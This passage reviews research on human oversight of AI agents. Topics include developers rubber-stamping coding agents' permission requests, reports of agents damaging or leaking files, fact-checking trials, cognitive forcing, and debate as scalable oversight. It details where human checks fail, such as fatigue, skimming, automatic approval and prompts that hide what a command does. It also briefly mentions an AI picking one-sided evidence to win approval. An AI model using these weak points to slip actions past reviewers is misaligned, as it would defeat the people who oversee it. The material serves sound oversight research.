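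Approving an agent's actions differs from reviewing the code it produces. A code reviewer usually reads a diff, a display of the lines added and removed, and can return to it later. Someone approving an action has to predict its effect, often in the middle of other work. That effect may also leave no trace in the code. If an agent opens a file of passwords while fixing a bug, a developer could read every line of the finished program without finding out.

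### What developers read in a request

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests and then surveyed 115 others. Eight of the 115 had never noticed an agent asking for permission. The other 107 answered questions about how they handle requests and could choose more than one answer.

| Reported practice | Share of 107 respondents |
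|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check which file the request names | 31.8% |
| Look at the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

About three-quarters of the developers said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of requests they did not expect. Many also have firm limits, such as never letting an agent see sensitive data (61.7%) or never giving it administrator rights (56.1%). But these limits protect developers only if they recognise a request that crosses one, which they may not do if they skim.

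People stop reading when requests become familiar or too numerous, or when a deadline is close. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but after many similar requests "stopped caring". Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster. Some interviewees also paid less attention when the agent ran in a sandbox, which may be sensible because a sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what the agent can damage.

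The number of actions agents take helps explain the fatigue. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected logs of almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. Agents took about nine actions for every message from the user, and almost half of these were shell commands. Many of the actions would not have needed approval, but a developer who had to approve even a few per message would soon face dozens of requests.

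Gomes and McPeak write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, a post by the coding-tool company Cursor, that people stop reading approval prompts carefully after seeing enough of them.

Salerno and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. A high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are rubber-stamping. If one request in a hundred were harmful, a developer who studied every request and refused only the harmful ones would approve 99%. Salerno and colleagues also describe a 2026 experiment by Ting Yan that gives stronger evidence of rubber-stamping. In the experiment, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, and a person had explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent went beyond what it should have done.

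If approvals partly reflect tiredness, they are a poor record of what developers want. Salerno and colleagues warn against tools that use past approvals to decide which actions to allow. Such a tool would treat approvals that a developer rushed through at the end of the day as her considered policy.

The survey relies on self-reports, which depend on how the question is asked. When Salerno and colleagues asked about attention to permissions in general, 70.1% of respondents said they paid close attention. Only 47.7% had said they read requests carefully, so at least 24 of the 107 respondents said they paid close attention without having said they read requests carefully.

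### Careful with code, less careful with actions

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The developers, recruited through social media, referrals and Prolific, reported how thoroughly they review generated code and how often they approve each of seven types of action without close review.

Of the 105 developers who said they carefully review most or all generated code, 61% often approve at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. In this sample, how carefully developers said they review code was therefore a poor guide to how closely they review actions. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a fairly large real difference.

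The 61% includes every developer who often approves at least one of the seven types of action without close review, so it is well above the share for any single type. Across all respondents, that share ran from 21%, for reading passwords and other sensitive files, to 36%, for using the internet or connected services. Quick approval departs from intended use, but Wu and colleagues treat it as a habit and not as a mistake, because it can be reasonable if the action is familiar or low in risk.

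Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without careful checking, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives developers something concrete to check. Cautious developers may also be more likely both to inspect diffs and to check risky actions.

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. It could still come from people who tend to agree with survey questions and so said yes to both. The result is weak evidence against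 warning developers about risks, because the researchers didn't assign developers to hear about incidents, and developers may have learned of them after their habits formed. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said that "horror stories" had made them more cautious.

Some responses may also have been unreliable. After their first checks, Wu and colleagues had 379 responses from people recruited through social media and referrals, but they discarded 251 of these because the participants had finished suspiciously fast. The main results were in the same direction among the Prolific participants, none of whom had finished that quickly.

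### What reviewers do and what they say they do

Neither survey recorded how anyone read a request, but *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) did record how people read code. It tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as each reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but some passages carried a label saying that an AI had generated them, along with the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Each passage had the label for some participants and not for others, so any difference in reading came from the label and not from the quality of the code.

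Participants looked longer at labelled passages when the code was complex. They spent about 15 extra seconds on one 25-line passage, an increase of 60%, but no meaningful extra time on very short ones. Khojah and colleagues also measured how far participants' eyes jumped between resting points, since short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest scanning. The label made no measurable difference to the length of the jumps, but many participants said in interviews that they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly.

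Conversely, 20 of the 32 said that the label had not changed their approach, but they still tended to glance at the labelled passages or their prompts.

Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time on the labelled code but did not scrutinise it more closely. This conclusion relies on the length of eye movements as the measure of thoroughness, and someone who looks at a difficult line for longer may be thinking harder about it. Although the files contained planted faults, the study did not assess whether participants found them, so it can't show whether the extra time helped. The label also came with highlighting and a prompt to compare the code with, and either could have held reviewers' attention regardless of who they thought wrote the code.

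The experiment studied code review rather than action approval, but it gives a reason to be wary of the 47.7% who say they read permission requests carefully. If reviewers misjudge how they read code in a quiet room with an eye tracker, developers may well misjudge how they read permission requests when they are busy.

### Reports of damaged and leaked files

Zhong and colleagues studied cases in which approval or other safeguards had failed. They gathered 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where developers share code and report faults, and the others from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. Of the 290 reports, 158 involved confirmed harm, and the rest were demonstrations of an attack or descriptions of a weakness.

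Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act with automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. Some reports belong in both groups, and many had other causes too, such as a mistake by the model.

Reading more carefully may not be enough when approval prompts are uninformative. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains, which the prompt doesn't show. In another case, a user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex proposed a dense chain of commands that checked for the file, replaced the word and searched the result. One of the options was to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that edits files directly. To choose well, the user had to understand the commands and anticipate what else `sed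 -i` might later change.

Sterz and colleagues include causal power and epistemic access among their conditions for effective oversight. A developer facing such a prompt has causal power, since she can refuse, but too little epistemic access. She could investigate before answering, for instance by opening the script. If she did this for every request, she would be like the workshop participants who regraded every answer, and using an agent would save her little labour.

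These reports show that such failures happen and how they unfold, but not how often. Calculating a rate would require the total number of sessions or approvals, and people don't report the ones in which nothing went wrong. Dramatic losses are also more likely to reach a public forum than small ones, and harm that nobody notices won't appear unless a security researcher finds it. So the figure of 105 in 290 doesn't mean that poor review causes 36% of accidents, and the counts of 80 and 31 don't establish that automatic approval is more dangerous than an obscure prompt. The reports also don't show how often a person would have caught the problem if the agent had asked.

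### More automatic approval and more interruptions

For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic examined records of sessions with Claude Code, its own coding agent. It found that people with fewer than 50 past sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 or more used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretch of work that follows one message from the user), compared with 5% for new users with around ten sessions.

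Comparing the first of these figures with the problem reports can't show whether automatic approval affects the risk. Automatic approval appears in 28% of the reports, which falls between 20% and 40% and would suggest no effect if the two sources were comparable. But only a third of the reports concern Claude Code, the periods differ, and people who describe an accident may not mention how they had set up approvals.

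Automatic approval may also rise for reasons other than growing trust or tiredness. Anthropic notes that Claude Code requires manual approval of each action by default, so some users may be adjusting the product to suit themselves once they know it. Experienced users may also have been different from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the report came out in February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day.

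An increase from 5% to 9% of turns interrupted is nearly a doubling, but it still leaves more than nine turns in ten uninterrupted. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* treated the increase as small, under a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

The logs that Baumann and colleagues collected offer an independent check. Claude Code users in their data interrupted the agent in 3.5 to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it wrote, and the rate stayed stable over time. Much more often, users let the agent finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. They did this after about 46% of prompts, and about as often in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code. Most of these developers were evidently paying attention to results, but they had all chosen to log their sessions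 in public and may be more engaged than most. The 46% is approximate because a language model classified the objections.

### Lapsed attention or a change of method

Developers may have stopped paying attention because they see the same harmless approval request repeatedly, so they stop reading and eventually turn the requests off. Or they may have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when it goes wrong. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed, and 69.2% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents.

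The rise in interruptions seems to favour the second reading, but it leaves out refusals. A developer who is asked to approve each step can stop a bad action by refusing it. Once she turns on automatic approval, she can only interrupt, so she could interrupt more often even if she objects less often overall. Suppose a turn contains four requests and she has a 7% chance of refusing each one, in line with Anthropic's approval figure. She then objects at least once in about 25% of turns (1 − 0.93⁴). If she switches to automatic approval and interrupts in 9% of turns, she interrupts more often but objects in almost two-thirds fewer turns. The figure of four requests is hypothetical, but the calculation shows why Anthropic would need to count refusals and interruptions together, for the same people before and after they change the setting.

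Wu and colleagues looked for signs that developers who give agents more freedom make up for it in other ways. These developers approved more actions without close review, and did not use more safeguards, such as restricting what the agent can access. This is some evidence against the idea that they deliberately changed their method of oversight. But Wu and colleagues only hypothesize that people who watch agents and interrupt them review the agents' requests less closely, and leave this for future studies to test.

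Click records alone won't show whether developers are watching closely, because a developer who watches closely and sees nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who isn't watching. A better test would place known mistakes (seeded errors) among the actions developers review.

| Evidence | If attention has lapsed | If developers now watch instead |
|---|---|---|
| Where the developer looks while the agent works | Mostly at other things | Mostly at the agent's output |
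| Seeded errors stopped, by refusal or interruption | Fewer than under step-by-step approval | As many or more |
| Timing of interruptions | After the damage is visible | Before the action or soon after it |

Both readings could be true of the same developer, who may watch closely for one sort of mistake and miss another. In Wu and colleagues' survey, the most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than the developer asked (51%). Only 34% had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Watching is well suited to catching misunderstandings, since an agent that misunderstands its task usually produces several steps of wrong work that someone can notice and undo.

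Watching an agent work, instead of approving each action, suits destructive commands much less well. The median Claude Code turn in Baumann and colleagues' data lasted about 20 seconds, and a deletion can finish before anyone has read the command. Among the problem reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user had recovered the files, 40% involved at least some permanent loss, though people may be more likely to report such cases. A developer who has switched to watching no longer approves these commands before they run, which is the only check early enough to stop them.

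A company could test this by giving its developers disposable copies of a project and turning on automatic approval for a random half of the developers. It would deliberately introduce misunderstandings and destructive commands, then count how many of each the two groups stop before they take effect.

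## Trials of interface designs

Surveys and logs can't show how developers would respond to a different approval prompt, because nobody assigned the developers to different prompts. With other oversight tools, researchers have run trials in which they give several groups the same items, vary what each group sees or has to do before answering, and compare the results. The most detailed of these trials tested the fact-checking assistant that Jain and colleagues built at Google DeepMind.

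### Sending doubtful sentences to people

The trial used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had judged each sentence, and Jain and colleagues treated the majority verdict as the right answer.

The assistant is a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on worked examples that people wrote. It can also do the fact-checkers' job alone, as an AI checker. It searches for evidence on each claim in a sentence and rates the sentence accurate only if every claim is accurate.

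The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and discarded any output that broke the required format, which left about 33 per sentence. The most common verdict became the checker's answer, and the share of remaining outputs with that verdict became its confidence score. For example, if the verdict is "accurate" in 20 of 33 outputs, the answer is "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61. The score was fairly well calibrated.

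Overall, the checker rated 87.7% of the sentences correctly. The 475 people who rated sentences without AI help were individually right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote of the five or six people who rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. A company that cared only about accuracy would therefore use the checker alone, unless it could identify sentences that people rate more accurately.

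The confidence score helps find them. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 0.62 or lower, the checker was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%. Sending those 280 to people and accepting the checker's verdict on the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%. Agarwal and colleagues' best arrangement for fact-checking similarly let the AI decide the cases where it was confident.

Judging by the published percentages, the checker made about 236 mistakes, about 111 of them on the 280 doubtful sentences. The other 125 or so were on sentences that nobody reviewed, so even perfect raters would have raised accuracy only to about 93.5%. The 89.3% may also be slightly inflated, because Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.62 using the same sentences they used to measure the gain.

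### Ten versions of the task

In a second wave, Jain and colleagues compared ten groups of about 72 people, with each person in only one group. One group worked without AI. Another saw only the checker's search results, and a third also saw the quotations it had picked out. Six groups saw various combinations of quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores. The last group saw a simple form of debate, with one complete output arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was inaccurate. Everyone with AI help had read that the assistant could make mistakes, and an on-screen warning repeated this.

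Only the search results with quotations significantly raised accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences, to 73.3%. A chart in the paper shows 69.3% for the unassisted group, but the appendix gives 67.3%. The separate figures for sentences the checker got right and wrong fit the lower number, so the gain was probably six percentage points, not four.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the checker was right | Accuracy when the checker was wrong | Overall accuracy |
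|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other two figures in its row. When raters also saw the checker's reasoning and verdicts, they did about 15 points better than unassisted raters on the sentences the checker got right and about 16 points worse on those it got wrong. They had moved towards the checker's answer without getting better at telling when to trust it. Raters who saw only search results and quotations did eight points better than unassisted raters when the checker was right and no worse when it was wrong.

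The loss on sentences the checker got wrong was statistically significant for three displays: the one in the last row, the same display with a confidence score, and a display of the overall verdict and confidence score alone. The other three displays with reasoning or verdicts showed smaller losses that could be due to chance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment with a similar result. Explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong, while over-reliance was lower when sources were cited.

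The evidence that quotations help is weaker than the evidence that verdicts can harm. Raters who saw quotations did better than the unassisted group, with a p-value of 0.023, but there were nine displays to compare with that group, and a strict correction for nine comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.006. Raters who saw quotations also did significantly better than those who saw the debate or the verdict with a confidence score, but not measurably better than those who saw the other displays.

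Quotations may have helped because people worked harder. Every display made raters slower, and those who saw quotations were among the slowest, perhaps because they opened the linked pages. But extra time alone wasn't enough, since raters who saw only search results took the longest and scored 68.7%, about the same as with no help. Jain and colleagues also offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy. The bonus did not raise overall accuracy, and raters who saw reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them.

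Worledge and colleagues' court assistant also gave a recommendation and explanation with its quotations, yet law students who used it did well. The type of case may explain the difference. The court assistant was right about 93% of the time, whereas the AI checker was unsure and often wrong about the 280 sentences. In Jain and colleagues' trial, on sentences where the checker was more confident, people did better with some of the fuller displays than with quotations alone, though the checker alone did better still. Showing a verdict does the most harm in doubtful cases, which are the ones a company would send to people.

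### When the raters had improved

To measure the benefit of routing and quotations together, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from 264 people who saw search results and quotations. Their majority vote on the 280 doubtful sentences brought overall accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for routing to unassisted people. However, this round was open to everyone who had taken part before, while the 89.3% came from people in the first wave. The two-point gain therefore includes any effect of practice as well as the effect of the quotations.

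The ten-group experiment gives a cleaner estimate, because all its groups worked at about the same time and shared no members. A gain of six points on 280 of the 1,918 sentences amounts to slightly less than one point across all of them. That figure is for individual raters, and the gain for a majority vote could be larger or smaller.

In the final wave, people working without AI were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 doubtful sentences, they scored 74.1%, up from 67.3% in the ten-group experiment. Quotations no longer made a measurable difference, and the fullest display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores, lowered accuracy to 70.0% (p = 0.004). Routing still helped, reaching 90.3% with unassisted people and 90.5% with people who saw quotations.

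Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice and conclude that designers will have to keep adjusting the help they give. This is plausible, because someone who is right 74% of the time has less to gain from a checker that is right 60.5% of the time, and more to lose by following it.

But practice may not be the whole explanation. The final wave drew on the same pool of raters, and those who found the work hard or dull may have dropped out, which would raise the average even if nobody improved. Some raters had done fact-checking tasks for other Google teams. Raters in the final wave could also take part in several conditions, so some unassisted raters may have learned good search habits from using the assistant in another condition. This would raise the unassisted scores and make the assistant look less useful. Comparing the same people's scores in the first and last waves would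 separate learning from changes in who took part, but it would not show what they had learned from.

### Making people think before they accept advice

Hospitals use checklists and deliberate pauses to make clinicians reconsider a first impression. Cognitive forcing applies the same idea to AI advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each, then replace it with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. In the others it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates, a mistake participants could spot by looking at the photograph.

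Some participants had no AI. Others saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence score when the AI was unsure. The researchers compared these groups with three forcing designs:

- Answer first: participants made their own choice, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- Wait: participants saw the suggestion only after 30 seconds, during which a message said the AI was processing the image.
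- On demand: participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

The three designs did not differ measurably from one another, so the table combines them.

| Participants who picked the right ingredient to remove | No AI | AI advice shown immediately | AI advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing reduced the share of people who chose the wrong ingredient on the AI's advice from 64% to 48%. This undid nearly half of the harm from bad advice, but people with no AI still did much better on the same meals. Forcing had less effect on the complete decision, which included choosing the best replacement. The share who followed bad advice throughout fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

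Overall accuracy hardly changed because participants' losses on the meals the AI got right offset their gains on the meals it got wrong. By a rough calculation from the published averages, forcing reduced their accuracy on the meals the AI got right from about 72% to 67%. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) interprets the experiment the same way, noting that forcing also reduced reliance on correct advice.

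This tradeoff looks worse when the AI is more accurate. If the same changes occurred with an AI that was right 95% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by nearly four percentage points. Forcing could still be worthwhile where a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm.

Buçinca and colleagues also describe a trade-off in which people did best when the AI was wrong if they used the designs they trusted and liked least. Across all participants, however, ratings of trust and willingness to use the system were only slightly lower with the forcing designs, and the differences were not significant. People did find the forcing designs more complex.

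The dislike was clearer among people high in need for cognition, the trait of enjoying mental effort. Buçinca and colleagues split participants into two halves by this trait and conclude that the high half benefited more from the forcing designs, despite trusting and liking them less. That conclusion depends on the measure. At finding the main source of carbohydrates when the AI was wrong, the halves improved by similar amounts, the high half from 8% to 29% and the low half from 9% to 26%. On the complete decision, which was harder, the high half improved from 2% to 11%, while the low half's rise from 3% to 6% could be chance. Forcing may have made both halves look at the plate, but helped fewer of the low half work out the best replacement.

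Later tests give mixed support for these designs. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence with AI recommendations. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that the recommendations caused, especially among people with a low need for cognition.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) had all 400 participants answer questions in logic and numerical estimation before they saw a language model's advice. It tested three changes to the advice: adding a disclaimer, highlighting words the model was unsure of, and implying the answer without stating it. These changes reduced over-reliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, and in some cases people became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice.

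Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested cognitive forcing on longer outputs, which are closer to what overseers now review. Their 214 participants read GPT-4o's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. After giving a first opinion, one group had to say what the AI had assumed in at least one step. A second group had to choose the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed". Accepting a faulty draft counted as over-reliance.

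The group that answered the assumptions question had the lowest rate of over-reliance, but its rate was significantly lower only than the what-if group's, which was the highest. None of the prompts led to a significantly different rate from having no prompt, although the paper's abstract describes the assumptions question as the most effective at reducing over-reliance. Participants nevertheless considered the what-if question more helpful than the assumptions question.

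The group sizes are another reason for caution. Ghosh and colleagues assigned people to the four groups in rotation, but 60 finished in the group without a prompt and only 45 in the assumptions group. If the groups started at the same size, at least a quarter of the assumptions group dropped out, and those who stayed may have been more careful than average.

The paper's statistical model, which adjusts for the task and the person, also contradicts its raw data. The assumptions group judged the outputs most accurately in the raw data but least accurately in the model. The model reverses the order of all four groups, and it shows people doing better on the faulty plans, although they did worse in the raw data. This could be because the researchers accidentally swapped the codes for right and wrong answers in the model. If so, the assumptions question might do better than no prompt in a corrected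 model, but until the researchers resolve the contradiction, the experiment is weak evidence for any of the prompts.

### Critiques and debates as displays

Some tools try to improve judgement by showing people the case against an answer. OpenAI's CriticGPT, which Nat McAleese and colleagues described in 2024, writes critiques of code. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did not outperform CriticGPT alone.

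A critic of this kind that reports more problems will usually find more real ones but also invent more. In a hypothetical case, a critic lists ten problems, six of them real, and a reviewer deletes three of the false ones and one of the real ones. The developer now has six reports to investigate, five of them real, but will miss a bug that the critic had found. Whether the reviewer has helped depends on how much harm the missed bug does compared with the time saved by not investigating three false reports.

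In a debate, the judge hears a case against each answer. Early results with human judges were mixed. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments from 2022 in which people argued about long reading passages in front of human judges. Neither one-turn nor two-turn debates significantly improved the judges' accuracy. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 took their place. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate in front of human and AI judges, and reported that debate led to more truthful answers.

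In most of this work, the debaters had read a passage that the judge could see only in short quotations, so debate could help simply by showing the judge the relevant lines. But an overseer of a more capable AI may have all the text and still be unable to follow the reasoning.

Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of gaps between judge and debaters, using only AI judges. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated questions from nine sets, including mathematics, logic and science, and the judges were mostly weaker models. When only the debaters could read the passage a question was about, debate made judges more accurate than they were alone, but giving them the passage worked at least as well. When judge and debaters had the same information, debate gave a small advantage or none.

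### An adviser who is wrong half the time

Debate looked better in these experiments when researchers compared it with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Michael et al., Khan et al. and Kenton et al. all assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time. In practice, an AI adviser would normally argue for the answer it thinks is right, so Recchia et al. used open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend.

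Whether an adviser chooses which answer to argue for or is assigned one can reverse the result of a comparison with debate. In an invented example, an AI would choose the right answer to 75% of two-option questions, and a judge follows her adviser 80% of the time. With open consultancy, where the AI argues for the answer it chooses, she is right 65% of the time (0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20). With an adviser assigned the wrong answer half the time, she is right 50% of the time (0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.20). If debate gives 62% accuracy, it beats the assigned adviser by 12 points but does 3 points worse than the adviser that chooses its answer, which is the kind she would have in practice.

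A more persuasive adviser makes the comparison even more favourable to debate. Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more with stronger advisers and so became less accurate. Outside the experiment, a stronger AI would usually also choose the right answer more often, but the experiment removed this benefit by assigning advisers the answer to argue for.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their assigned adviser is a weak comparison. They use it to simulate a worst case in which people giving feedback can't tell right answers from wrong ones, so an AI trained on that feedback might argue for either. This is a reasonable test of whether a judge can resist a misleading adviser, but not of whether debate is better than ordinary AI advice.

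They therefore also tested an adviser that chose its own side. The AI judges found it equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. When the same model had to defend its choice against an opponent, the judges accepted its right answers slightly less often and its wrong answers much less often. This result is better evidence for debate as a safeguard, though it covers only AI judges.

### Newer debates with human judges

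*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, which people often judge by what they already believe. Human judges were right 63.2% of the time before the debates and 70.1% afterwards. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among judges with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% with debate but fell from 63.4% to 55.9% with a single adviser.

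The judges' improvement over their first answers is the more informative result, because it doesn't depend on how often the adviser argued for the false side. Some of that improvement could still have come from thinking about the claim for longer. A comparison group that reconsidered its answers without hearing any arguments would show how much came from the extra thinking.

A smaller experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), used questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate (p = 0.028), while a single adviser brought no improvement (51.3% before, 48.8% after). But the debate judges started ten points lower, so they had more room to improve, and an unusually low first score tends to rise on a second try. The paper also says that the benefit carried over to related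 subtopics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the data don't support that claim (p = 1.0).

According to the paper's title, weaker AI models did not improve as judges. If this holds up, researchers can't assume that results with AI judges apply to people, or vice versa.

People do not always benefit from debate, though. In Jain and colleagues' ten-group experiment, raters who saw opposing outputs scored 64.9%, slightly below the unassisted group. They did not over-rely on the AI, but they did not benefit from it when it was right either. The model had not been trained to argue both sides, and the display was twice as long as any other, so raters may have ignored it. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, showing people two opposing arguments also left overall accuracy about the same.

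### Changing what people do or removing what misleads them

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* divides remedies for over-reliance into those that encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the AI is. Cognitive forcing and the display of quotations would both belong to the first group. Cognitive forcing is meant to change what people do, for example by making them form an opinion first, while the quotations display removes a verdict that could mislead them.

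*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that cognitive forcing still centers on the machine's recommendation, since the explanations support only the recommended decision. In two of Buçinca and colleagues' three designs, all participants eventually saw the AI's suggestion, and in the third they could ask for it, so a wrong suggestion could still mislead them. Raters who saw only quotations never learned the checker's verdict, so even careless raters couldn't copy it.

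For this reason, better accuracy with quotations doesn't prove that people checked more. Jain and colleagues suggest that the display made raters engage analytically. The extra time raters took is consistent with this, but they may simply have had more to read. A trial could test this by recording whether raters open the links and by including some genuine quotations that mislead out of context. Checking the sources should help raters catch some of these, whereas merely having no verdict to copy would not.

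If the improvement comes mainly from removing the verdict, it does not depend on people's diligence. But people also lose the verdict when it is right. On sentences the checker got right, raters were 79% accurate with quotations alone and 86% accurate when they also saw the reasoning and verdicts. The designer also has to know which part of the output misleads people. An AI that had learned to win approval could select one-sided quotations, and hiding its verdict would then do little good.

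A habit of checking could catch mistakes the designer had not foreseen, including a one-sided selection of evidence. But checking takes effort every time, and participants in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment worked for only about 15 minutes. The experiment can't show whether overseers who must answer before seeing the AI's advice would still think about their answers after several hundred cases.

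## Trials of warnings, instruction and AI courses

Training, unlike a better display, is supposed to stay with overseers wherever they work. The simplest kind is telling people that the AI makes mistakes, that people tend to trust machines too much, or how to check an answer properly. This can range from one sentence on a screen to a 20-hour course. In another kind, people practice on an AI's actual failures and find out for themselves how it goes wrong.

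A trial can show that such training works only if it compares people who had it with people who didn't. Recchia and colleagues gave written guidelines to everyone who had AI help, and Jain and colleagues did the same with warnings, so their experiments can't show whether the guidelines or warnings worked.

A trial has to measure how people respond to right advice as well as wrong advice, because a course that made people distrust all of an AI's advice would also reduce their acceptance of wrong advice. In an invented example, an AI is right on 80% of two-option questions, and two courses are equally good at stopping people from accepting its wrong answers.

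| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No course | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| Course that makes people distrust the AI | 75% | 45% | 71% |
| Course that helps people spot its errors | 88% | 45% | 81% |

The two courses would score the same in a trial that gave people only wrong advice, although one of them lowers accuracy by nine percentage points.

### A sentence about the AI's errors

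In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested very short warnings in three experiments. Participants played clinicians looking for an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in pictures of tissue. A simulated AI labelled each of the first 60 pictures positive or negative. It got ten wrong, all with the same 60/40 mix of colours. To test whether participants had picked up this mistake, the researchers then had them classify 25 more pictures without the AI.

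The table gives participants' error rates on the kind of picture that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

| Experiment | What participants read | Errors with the AI on | Errors after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of the AI's advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of the AI's advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about errors | 29% | 19% |
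| 2 | AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | Nothing about errors | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | Nothing about errors | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | The same warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, with 175 university students, Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the AI's errors protects people better than stressing its accuracy. The averages are consistent with this, but the difference between those two groups was well within chance. The only groups that differed significantly were students told that 20% of the advice was wrong and students told nothing. They differed only in the second half of the assisted phase, by which time the uninformed students were following the AI more. Even the overall effect of the information on errors made while the AI was on was no longer significant (p = 0.068) when the analysis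 accounted for which colour indicated disease. Two earlier studies by Kim and Song, which Vicente and Matute cite, also found no difference between the two wordings.

The second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, gives the best evidence for warnings. A general statement that AI systems can make mistakes reduced errors by about 13 percentage points, both while the AI was on and afterwards (p = 0.005 across the whole task). When Vicente and Matute repeated the experiment with 243 people, the same statement made a difference of only three points while the AI was on, which could easily be due to chance. The two results are compatible, and a rough pooling based on the published averages and standard deviations suggests that the warning reduced errors made while the AI was on by about nine points, with a plausible range from one to sixteen.

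The warning in the third experiment may have protected people from picking up the AI's bias, but the evidence is weak. The direct test is to compare warned with unwarned people, and the difference between them after the AI was off (15% against 24%) was not significant. Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still protected people, because those who had read it did not differ significantly from those who had never had an AI, whereas unwarned people did.

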